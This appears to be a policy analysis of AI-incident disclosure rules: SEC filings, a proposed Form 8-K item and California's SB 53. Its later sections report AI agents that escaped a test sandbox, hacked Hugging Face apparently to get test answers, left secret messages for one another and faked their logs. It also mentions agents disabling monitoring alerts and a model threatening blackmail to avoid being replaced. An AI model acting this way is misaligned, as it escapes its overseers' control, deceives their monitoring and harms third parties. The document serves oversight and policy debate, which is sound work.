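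The company also warned that AI could speed up its research so much that it could no longer evaluate and safeguard new models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz of the newsletter thezvi points out that using AI to improve AI is also the core of Anthropic's business plan. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much the company would be willing to sacrifice for safety. He also says that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Investors worried about safety would learn more from that limit than from further warnings about rogue AI.

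One of the warnings is useful to people who don't own shares. Anthropic said the damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be so large that it couldn't get insurance to cover them. Potential victims can infer that Anthropic might be unable to compensate them.

Anthropic's reputation for caution may partly explain why it disclosed more than SpaceX. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". A company that sells shares on that basis would struggle to defend omitting a serious failure.

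### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic's owners

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Public shareholders can't outvote either group.

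The Trust gives Anthropic a check that SpaceX lacks, because people who don't profit from a release choose most of the directors. The check may be weaker than it looks, since Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The founders' special share disappears only 450 days after the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 consecutive days.

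Anthropic's largest investors also have interests that could conflict with those of other shareholders. At the offering price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. The rule on related-party transactions covers outside owners only if they hold more than 5% of a class of voting stock, and Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold nonvoting shares. Amazon might therefore fall outside the rule, but Anthropic disclosed the agreement anyway.

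SpaceX is another of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms extending into 2029, at a rate that should reach about $3.1 billion a month. A safety failure that damaged Anthropic's business badly enough could therefore matter to SpaceX's shareholders too, even if SpaceX had no part in it.

### After the listings

Both companies now have to keep investors informed, but not necessarily quickly. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) of June 23 and another three days later reported a bond sale under "Other Events", an optional item. SpaceX could also report a failure of Grok's safeguards there, but that item wouldn't require it to. Nasdaq's rules call for prompt disclosure of material news, though shareholders generally can't sue to enforce them.

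Anthropic's first annual report isn't due until the end of March 2027. Anthropic may have a practical reason to disclose a serious failure sooner, because employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading. An employee who knows about an undisclosed material failure can't lawfully sell, so Anthropic would have to announce the failure or stop the people who know about it from trading.

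## A proposed AI-incident report to investors

SpaceX and Anthropic now have public shareholders, but no item on Form 8-K specifically requires them to announce that a safety procedure has failed. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes an item for AI incidents. It would work much like the SEC's 2023 rule requiring listed companies to announce serious cyberattacks within days. The SEC's chairman sees no need for disclosure rules specific to AI, and business groups are trying to get the cyberattack rule repealed.

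### What the proposal would change

Ilan Strauss, an economist, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, wrote the policy brief with Sruly Rosenblat and Isobel Moure for the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit. President Trump had recently proposed that listed companies report every six months instead of every quarter. The four argued that if quarterly reports ended, investors should get better reports of important events in return. The brief discloses that O'Reilly has a stake in the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which had also proposed less frequent reporting.

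They made five recommendations:

- The SEC's staff should publish guidance on which AI events are material. Their examples include systemic model failures, major outages, the loss of an outside model that a product depends on, and significant changes to safety guardrails.
- Form 8-K should have an item for material AI incidents.
- Annual reports should have a section on how the company tests and monitors its AI, who is accountable for it, and which suppliers it depends on. Machine-readable tags would make companies easier to compare.
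- The SEC should keep prosecuting companies that mislead investors about AI.
- The government should reverse the 2012 changes in the law that let very large companies stay private.

The guidance would also tell companies which warning signs to look for, such as an unusual rise in how often users get around a model's safeguards. A warning sign wouldn't automatically require a filing, but the company's lawyers would have to consider whether to make one. *Quality over Quantity* (Social Science Research Council, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, pointed out that companies already monitor such figures internally, so the extra work should be modest.

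The Form 8-K item would cover only failures that have "a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance, or financial results". A skipped safety check that had no consequences would probably not qualify. A lawyer could argue that skipping a check affects compliance if it breaches SB 53, but the maximum fine is trivial for a large developer.

The annual section might do more about skipped checks. Under *Macquarie*, a company can avoid liability for half-truths by saying nothing about its testing, but an annual description of that testing could be misleading if the company had skipped a check. The proposal would do little about leadership conflicts, since investors would learn who is accountable for AI but not what else that person owns.

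### The cybersecurity rule

In *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, Jia traces the SEC's cybersecurity rule from staff guidance in 2011 to Commission guidance in 2018 and a binding rule in 2023. She thinks AI disclosure should develop the same way, starting with staff guidance.

| Element | Cybersecurity rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | Proposed AI item |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies under the SEC's public reporting rules | The same, and more private companies if the 2012 changes are reversed |
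| To whom | The SEC and the public | The same |
| Trigger | A cybersecurity incident that the company finds material | An AI incident with a material effect on the company |
| Clock | Four business days from the finding of materiality | Presumably the same |
| Content | The incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material or likely material impact | Not specified |
| Delay | The U.S. Attorney General can delay disclosure on national-security grounds | Not specified |
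| Penalty | SEC enforcement | The same |

*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* explains that the rule's four-day deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident is material, not from the attack, as people often describe it. A company that discovers a breach in March and concludes in April that it is material can lawfully report it in April. The rule requires the company to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, but sets no number of days. This gives investigators time to find out what happened, but it also lets managers, who may dread the announcement, decide when the four days begin.

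A company can use the national-security delay only if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. An AI item would need a similar provision, because a public filing about a model that gave expert help with a weapon could show other people what to ask it before the developer had fixed the problem.

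The rule also added Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk and how the board and management oversee it. They must do this even if nobody has attacked them.

Strauss and colleagues write that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked". They say that companies now disclose incidents faster and in a more comparable form, appear to spend more on the problem, and adapted easily because of the earlier guidance. Jia also says that companies adjusted to the requirements with little difficulty. But neither offers a before-and-after comparison that separates the rule's effect from that of growing public attention to hacking. Even if filings improved, this wouldn't show that companies had fewer breaches.

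Some companies evidently don't find the rule so easy. In April 2026 the American Bankers Association and four other associations asked the SEC to rescind both Item 1.05 and Item 106, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). If the SEC kept them, the groups wanted explicit legal protection for what companies disclose and a definition of an incident closer to the one banking regulators use. Banks would benefit from disclosing less, but they already report computer-security incidents to their own regulators, so their complaint about mismatched definitions is reasonable.

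The rule was still in force in late 2026. The SEC has had a joint petition to rescind Item 1.05 since 2025, and its *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists letters from manufacturers, a bank and consumer groups. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106. According to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), SEC staff appear to be reviewing the agency's non-financial disclosure rules line by line, and some other SEC reforms could become final in early 2027. The SEC does not appear to have formally proposed repealing Item 1.05, but it is unlikely to create an AI version while it considers whether to keep the original.

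### How much companies already report

To show that companies disclose too little about AI, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 1, 2022 and September 18, 2025. They used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to classify the tone of those with enough readable text. It labelled 4,952 filings positive (two-thirds of those classified), 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. Most concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals and computing contracts, and few discussed safety.

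This is weaker evidence of a gap than it looks. Companies use Form 8-K largely to announce deals, so positive filings would probably outnumber negative ones even if every company reported every failure honestly. A better test would start with a list of known AI incidents at listed companies and check how many led to a filing. The paper also doesn't report whether the model's labels were checked against human judgement.

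They found that companies mostly report AI's effects on their business under "Other Events", the optional item that SpaceX used to report its bond sale. They concluded that companies don't know where such events belong. That may be true, but companies have few alternatives when no item covers AI specifically.

Among the largest companies, Amazon made 14 of these filings in almost three years, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet nine. They were spending enormous sums on AI, but hardly any single event is large enough to matter to their shareholders. Strauss and colleagues conclude that a mandatory annual section would reveal more about them than a new Form 8-K item.

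Annual reports already mention AI much more than they used to. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) searched over 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Only two of the 385 matches checked by hand had nothing to do with AI. But one mention was enough for a company to count, so the 43% is little evidence of the quality of the disclosure.

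Two researchers assessed the quality of disclosures by reading AI-related passages from 50 companies: the ten largest US technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. On average, a company devoted 11 sentences to legal risks and eight to competition, but only five to risks such as misuse, bias and system failure. None of the 50 disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities or from several AI systems interacting. The technology companies tended to blame other people's misuse of AI rather than flaws in their own systems.

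That sample included Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all of which develop advanced models, so the lack of disclosure about dangerous capabilities is striking. However, Anthropic has since described its models' "self-preserving" behaviour in its registration statement, so existing rules can lead companies to make such disclosures. The researchers also found a lot of boilerplate, standard language that could appear in almost any company's report, but they had no systematic way to measure it.

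Strauss and colleagues also cite shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. There were seven in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 by the time they wrote. They call this growth nearly exponential, but two full years and part of a third are little evidence for that. The lawsuits may also show that the existing antifraud rules are working.

### The Advisory Committee and the SEC's reply

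The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel that represents investors' interests to the agency, reached a similar diagnosis. According to Sherman and Lewin (2025), in *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*, it found that companies were trying to report on AI but that their disclosures "remain uneven and inconsistent". It made three recommendations:

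1. The SEC should require each company to adopt a definition of "artificial intelligence".
2. Companies should disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI, if they do.
3. Companies should report separately on how they use AI and, where material, on its effects on their internal operations and on consumers.

The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) show that 14 members voted for the recommendations, two voted against and two abstained. The first recommendation matters because investors can't compare two companies' AI spending if one of them counts ordinary statistics as AI. But the recommendations are much milder than the proposal by Strauss and colleagues. None would require a company to report an incident, and the committee wanted to fit them into existing disclosure items.

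Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, rejected even this before the committee had voted. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he said that investors could rely on "our current principles-based rules", which already require companies to disclose AI's material effects on their results, risks and business model. He warned against writing detailed requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. Commissioner Hester Peirce also saw no need for AI-specific guidance, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025). The committee's vote is advisory, so the SEC doesn't have to act on it. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI Strategy Governance and the Discipline of Principles* (2026) reports that Atkins was still defending principles-based rules in March 2026.

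Atkins has a reasonable case. A rule written for the AI of 2025 could be obsolete by the time companies had learned to comply with it, whereas a duty to disclose what matters to investors adapts without being rewritten. He also worries about overload. In January 2026, his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* cited Justice Thurgood Marshall's warning about burying shareholders in an "avalanche" of trivial information. In July, he added in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* that companies spend a great deal on reports that investors struggle to understand or ignore.

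The overload objection is stronger against the annual section than against the Form 8-K item. Every company would have to write the section even if it had nothing to report, and many would copy the previous year's. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved. Machine-readable tags would only make boilerplate easier to compare. The SEC could reduce it by asking for facts that differ between companies, such as how many releases went ahead without a required test.

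A Form 8-K item for material incidents, by contrast, would in principle add no trivial information. Cautious lawyers might file reports on doubtful cases, but a few extra notices wouldn't overwhelm investors. The item would mainly change when companies disclose, which Atkins's reply to the committee didn't address. Under the existing rules, a company can usually wait until its next periodic report to disclose a material AI failure.

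The wait may soon get longer, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, Atkins described Form 8-K as another way companies could keep investors informed. If the SEC adopts this change without adding an AI item, investors will get the less frequent reports Trump wanted without the stronger event reporting Strauss and colleagues asked for in return.

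### A break-in during a test

Suppose a listed developer is testing a model's hacking skills. The model is supposed to attack a simulated network, but it gets onto the internet and breaks into a real hospital company, which has to turn ambulances away for two days. If the proposed item copied the cybersecurity rule's deadline, it might work as follows (the dates are invented).

| Date | What happens | The four-day clock |
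|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | The model breaks into the hospital company | Not running |
| Thursday, March 4 | The developer's engineers discover the break-in | Not running, but the developer must assess materiality without unreasonable delay |
| Monday, March 15 | Managers conclude that the incident is material | Starts |
| Friday, March 19 | The developer files Form 8-K | Ends |

Investors would learn of the break-in 18 days after it happened. That is a long time in an emergency, but much better than waiting for a quarterly report. If the managers decided on March 15 that the incident was immaterial, no reporting deadline would apply.

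The existing cybersecurity rule probably wouldn't cover the developer, because it concerns incidents that endanger the reporting company's own systems or data. The hospital company would have to consider filing if it were listed, but the developer whose model attacked it might not. The developer's position would be less clear if the model had also compromised the developer's own network as it left. An AI item would close this gap by covering harm that a company's AI does to others, if the harm materially affected that company.

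That condition is the proposal's biggest weakness. Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion and expects to pay $300 million in compensation, fines and legal fees. This is 0.03% of its value, and many lawyers would call it immaterial. For a competitor worth $3 billion, the same bill would be 10% and would almost certainly require a report. The rule would therefore be least likely to cover the richest developers, which can generally afford to train the most powerful models. Even patient deaths might not change this result much, because they would count only through their effect on the company.

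Under *Basic*, the developer's managers would also have to consider what the break-in implied about the risk of future accidents. If they thought it raised the chance of a $500 billion accident by two percentage points, the expected loss would rise by $10 billion, far more than the direct cost of the break-in, and they might have to report it. But if they thought the cause was a badly configured test that engineers had since fixed, they could estimate that the risk had barely increased. An honest manager could believe either, and outsiders would have trouble proving that the estimate was unreasonable.

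A trigger based on business effects can also make a cautious developer more likely to have to report than a reckless one. If the developer withdrew the model from sale for a month, it would lose revenue and customers, which could make the break-in a material event. If it kept selling the model, it could more plausibly claim that the break-in had not materially affected the business.

The SEC could reduce these problems by naming some events that companies must report whatever they cost the company, as its related-party rules do for transactions above $120,000. Unauthorized access by a company's AI to someone else's computers would be a good candidate, because it is fairly easy to define and its seriousness doesn't depend on the company's share price. But such a rule would abandon the materiality standard that Strauss and colleagues want to build on, and Atkins would presumably object even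 more strongly.

The item wasn't designed mainly for such cases. Its examples are a model that misprices loans and an outage that interrupts a service. In an essay published the same month, *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) wrote that market competition, "not rogue models", drives the risks that companies need to disclose. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The contrast between competition and rogue models now looks too sharp, since a company racing its competitors may also test dangerous models carelessly. Their item could still cover a rogue model, but only if the incident became expensive enough for the developer.

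### Companies that stay private

OpenAI was private, so it would not have had to file the proposed report about Hugging Face anyway. Strauss and colleagues blame the JOBS Act of 2012. Before the Act, a company had to start reporting publicly once it had 500 shareholders. The Act raised that threshold to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet certain income or wealth tests. Employees who receive shares as pay don't count towards either limit. A special purpose vehicle, which pools many people's money to buy shares, counts as a single shareholder, so a company can have far more investors than its official shareholder count.

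When counting shareholders, the authors would include each person behind an investment vehicle and exempt fewer employees. They would also limit how much a company can raise under Regulation D, the SEC's main exemption for private offerings, before it must begin public reporting. They suggest a lifetime limit of $1 billion or 250 shareholders. OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March 2026 round alone.

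SpaceX and Anthropic have listed voluntarily since the proposal was written, which weakens the case for forcing companies into public reporting. But the rest of the proposal still depends on that requirement. Every new duty that applies only to public companies gives private ones another reason to stay private, and a developer with serious safety problems would have the most to gain from waiting to list. A listed company that relied on OpenAI's models might have to report an OpenAI failure that disrupted its own business, even though OpenAI itself would not have to.

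Atkins also wants more companies to go public, but he wants to encourage them by making it less burdensome. The United States has about 4,700 exchange-listed companies, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997, and he attributes much of the decline to excessive regulation. Lowering the 2,000-shareholder threshold would require Congress to act, though the SEC could probably change on its own how it counts the investors behind a special purpose vehicle.

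## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had no public shareholders in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. But it was subject to California's SB 53, which requires both private and listed developers to report certain accidents to the state. The breach was the first big test of that duty. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, concluded that OpenAI didn't have to file one. That conclusion is almost certainly right under the parts of the law that apply only when somebody has suffered serious harm, but much less clearly right under a part about models that deceive their own developer.

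### What developers must tell the state

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to tell Cal OES about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The duty doesn't depend on the developer's revenue or on whether it has released the model. The report must give the date, describe the incident briefly, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it was associated with internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

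Because the 15 days run from discovery, a company can't delay the deadline by debating whether the incident is important, as it can under the SEC's cybersecurity rule. But the statute doesn't define discovery. If engineers notice odd network traffic in May and work out in July that a model caused it, the company will argue that the 15 days began in July. A company may amend its report when it learns more, so it has little excuse for waiting to report until its investigation is complete.

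Members of the public can also submit reports through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack itself. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

None of this information goes directly to investors. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train models this large, so Cal OES may have trouble giving useful details without identifying the company involved.

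Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The state could learn from these summaries about risks from unreleased models, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face breach. But the summaries are confidential, give the company's own view of its risks, and don't have to list things that have gone wrong.

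Only the attorney general can sue over violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for each. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to. A large developer also risks the penalty if it fails to follow its own safety framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. However, it doesn't have to report breaking the framework. If its staff skip a required check and nothing bad happens, the company has violated SB 53 but has no incident to report.

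### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The statute defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
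- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

As in SB 53's whistleblower provisions, the threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model behaves in one of a few listed ways. Intangible property counts, so the destruction of valuable data could qualify, but a fall in share value doesn't. An accident that reduced a developer's market value by $100 billion would clearly be material to its investors, but that loss alone wouldn't make it a critical safety incident.

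Because the first category requires harm, a developer wouldn't have to report under it if a hostile government stole the weights of its best model, unless the theft led to somebody's death or injury. By then the report would be too late to prevent the harm, and the developer might never learn that the stolen model had played a part. The law's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more widely, to include unauthorized access that leads to the loss of property. Stolen weights are presumably property, so a theft could count as a critical safety incident there without the developer having to report it.

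Only the deception category can cover a near miss. Advocates of the law presented this category as a world first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, according to Mint's *California enacts AI safety law targeting tech giants*. The article's example was a model that lies about how well its controls prevent it from helping to build a biological weapon. The developer would have to report the lie if it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody had tried to build the weapon.

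### What SB 1047 would have covered

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, got a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047 would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting their models to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill defined such an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack. It listed several ways this could happen:

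- A model acts autonomously in a way that no user requested.
- Someone steals, releases or gains access to its weights, or the weights escape.
- Technical or administrative controls fail critically.
- Someone uses the model without authorization to cause or enable a critical harm.

The theft of weights by a hostile government would have been reportable within three days, even if nobody was hurt, as long as it demonstrably raised the risk, which would be easy to argue.

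SB 53 was broader before the legislature amended it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and kept developers' assessments of internal-use risk from the public. The committee said the bill was narrowed to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law.

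The industry argued that companies shouldn't spend time on dangers that might not exist. The Chamber of Progress, a tech trade group, complained that even the final law made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" at the expense of "actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). A better argument for requiring harm before a failure must be reported is that it gives companies a clearer rule. A developer knows whether somebody has died, but reasonable people can disagree about whether an event has increased the risk of mass casualties. The drawback is that the state learns about a dangerous failure only after it has hurt people.

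### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about a safety procedure, and nobody claimed that the alleged breach had hurt anyone. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as capable of facilitating serious cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without special safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI wrote the framework voluntarily, but SB 53 had made it legally binding a few weeks before the release.

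OpenAI denied breaking the law. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and OpenAI said its framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous.

The framework's ambiguity gives OpenAI only a partial defence, because SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to comply. If the attorney general persuaded a court that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI would have violated the law even if it had honestly misread its own document. He doesn't appear to have tried to make that case in court, so the dispute has had no public result.

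The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published its framework and an account of the model's safety. SB 53 requires large developers to publish both, which is an advantage over the confidential reporting system. But outsiders can only compare what a company promised with what it says it did. They will find it harder to catch a company that makes vague promises, and they may never catch one that doesn't disclose a skipped test.

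### The breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI internally tested its models' hacking ability. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

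Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The activity inside its systems lasted roughly two and a half days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board the agents were using to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack.

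The damage seems to have been small compared with the scale of the attack. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested they were connected with tests of hacking skill. It found no effect on other customers' models or data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own test and announced the connection on July 21, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

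If the breach was a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on July 21, the company had until August 5 to report it to Cal OES. A report would have added little to the public announcement unless it contained more detail. But if discovery meant noticing the irregular activity in May, the deadline could have passed before the attack on Hugging Face began. A report then might have prompted somebody to ask whether the tests should continue.

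### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The table compares the breach with each kind of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights that causes death or injury | No reported injury, and no reported theft of a frontier model's weights | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, one of the listed behaviours, but caused no reported deaths or damage near $1 billion | Almost certainly not |
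| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody reported an injury | No |
| Deception of the developer | The agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |

The statute defines the risk in its catastrophe category by size, so it's hard to see how the risk of a rogue cyberattack could "materialize" without the deaths or the billion dollars in damage. A lawyer might still try to extend the category by arguing that the risk had materialized on a small scale.

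Many press accounts left out the deception category and so made SB 53 sound narrower than it is. KQED wrote that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also described reportable incidents as those involving deaths, injuries or the materialization of a catastrophic risk. The exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED reported, because it appears only in the deception category and applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

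The evidence of deception comes from a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Mission Local's summary of the report, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own logs. Developers use logs to see what an agent has done, so faking them looks like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring. OpenAI could respond that the agents were trying to score well on a test, not to fool its staff. The phrase "to subvert" does suggest a purpose, and it is difficult to prove what a model was trying to do. But an agent has little reason to falsify a record of its actions unless it is trying to avoid detection.

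The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI much, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. The exclusion makes sense for experiments in which researchers tempt a model to misbehave, since a state emergency office doesn't need an urgent report about those. In one example from the Assembly committee's analysis, researchers let a model discover that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him. But nobody at OpenAI had arranged for the agents to fake their logs or attack another company.

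OpenAI's best counterargument is that a hacking test rewards models for getting around controls, particularly when the developer has turned off the usual filters, so some deception was foreseeable. I think a court would be more likely to distinguish between behaviour a test was designed to produce and behaviour it happened to produce. When the bill was signed, Mint described the provision as covering deceptive behaviour "during testing", which would make little sense if every test were exempt.

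The requirement that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk is harder to assess. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company without their developer's knowledge. A similar attack on a hospital network or power grid could plausibly kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that prompted it.

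The deception category plausibly applied to the breach, but a company acting in good faith could have concluded that it did not. The agents took very little, and the public had no access to the most capable model involved. The statute also gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. OpenAI could say that the breach only revealed a risk that already existed, but the test is whether the model's conduct "demonstrates" the increased risk, so revealing it may be enough.

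A later disclosure may fit the category better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations would be harder to invoke because the agents were doing work for the company. OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much danger their conduct demonstrated.

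No court has interpreted the deception category. Cal OES has no express power to clarify the definition by regulation, and only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties. Until a court interprets the category, each developer has to decide what it covers, and a developer that decides wrongly risks a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

### Cal OES's defence and Wiener's claim

At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local's account doesn't mention him analyzing the deception category. He testified about two weeks before METR's findings became public, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

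Cal OES defended the law after those findings came out. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The limit is sensible because AI companies suffer ordinary phishing and data theft, and an emergency office would gain little from hearing about all of it. But that doesn't explain why the state shouldn't hear about the Hugging Face breach, since a law could easily distinguish between an attack on an AI company and an attack by its models.

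Newsom's office offered a different defence, saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the department has to review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to reconsider the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that mattered here.

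Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right. No user had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the controls that should have contained them failed, so the breach fits at least two of those pathways. But the state would still have had to show that the breach demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have contested this with much the same arguments it could use about the deception category in SB 53.

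SB 1047's annual outside audits would have made a bigger difference. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a policy group whose predecessor sponsored SB 53, said mandatory audits could have led companies to take extra measures against this sort of incident. Unlike an incident report, which is written afterwards, an audit might have found the weak test environment before the agents escaped. California representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they didn't regret it. Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

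The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether companies have had no reportable incidents or have failed to report them.

### What outside investigators could examine

The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators to whom it chose to give access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published a report in late August. Their evidence covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May.

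According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine:

- how effective OpenAI's safeguards related to the incident were;
- the extent of its security failures;
- how well it investigated and fixed the problem;
- whether it acted appropriately on what it knew at the time.

The resulting report contains valuable evidence about how the agents behaved, including the faked logs. But the investigators had agreed not to look into the subjects that would reveal a safety-process failure. For instance, it would matter a great deal to a regulator or an investor if engineers reported the activity in May and managers carried on testing. Calvin said the investigators had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures".

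OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting outsiders in, since SB 53 doesn't require it. It also had legitimate reasons to keep some security details private. But a company that can set the scope of an investigation can direct attention to its models and away from its managers. WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal had a similar weakness for the public, because OpenAI decided how much of it to publish.

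### The incidents that nobody had to report

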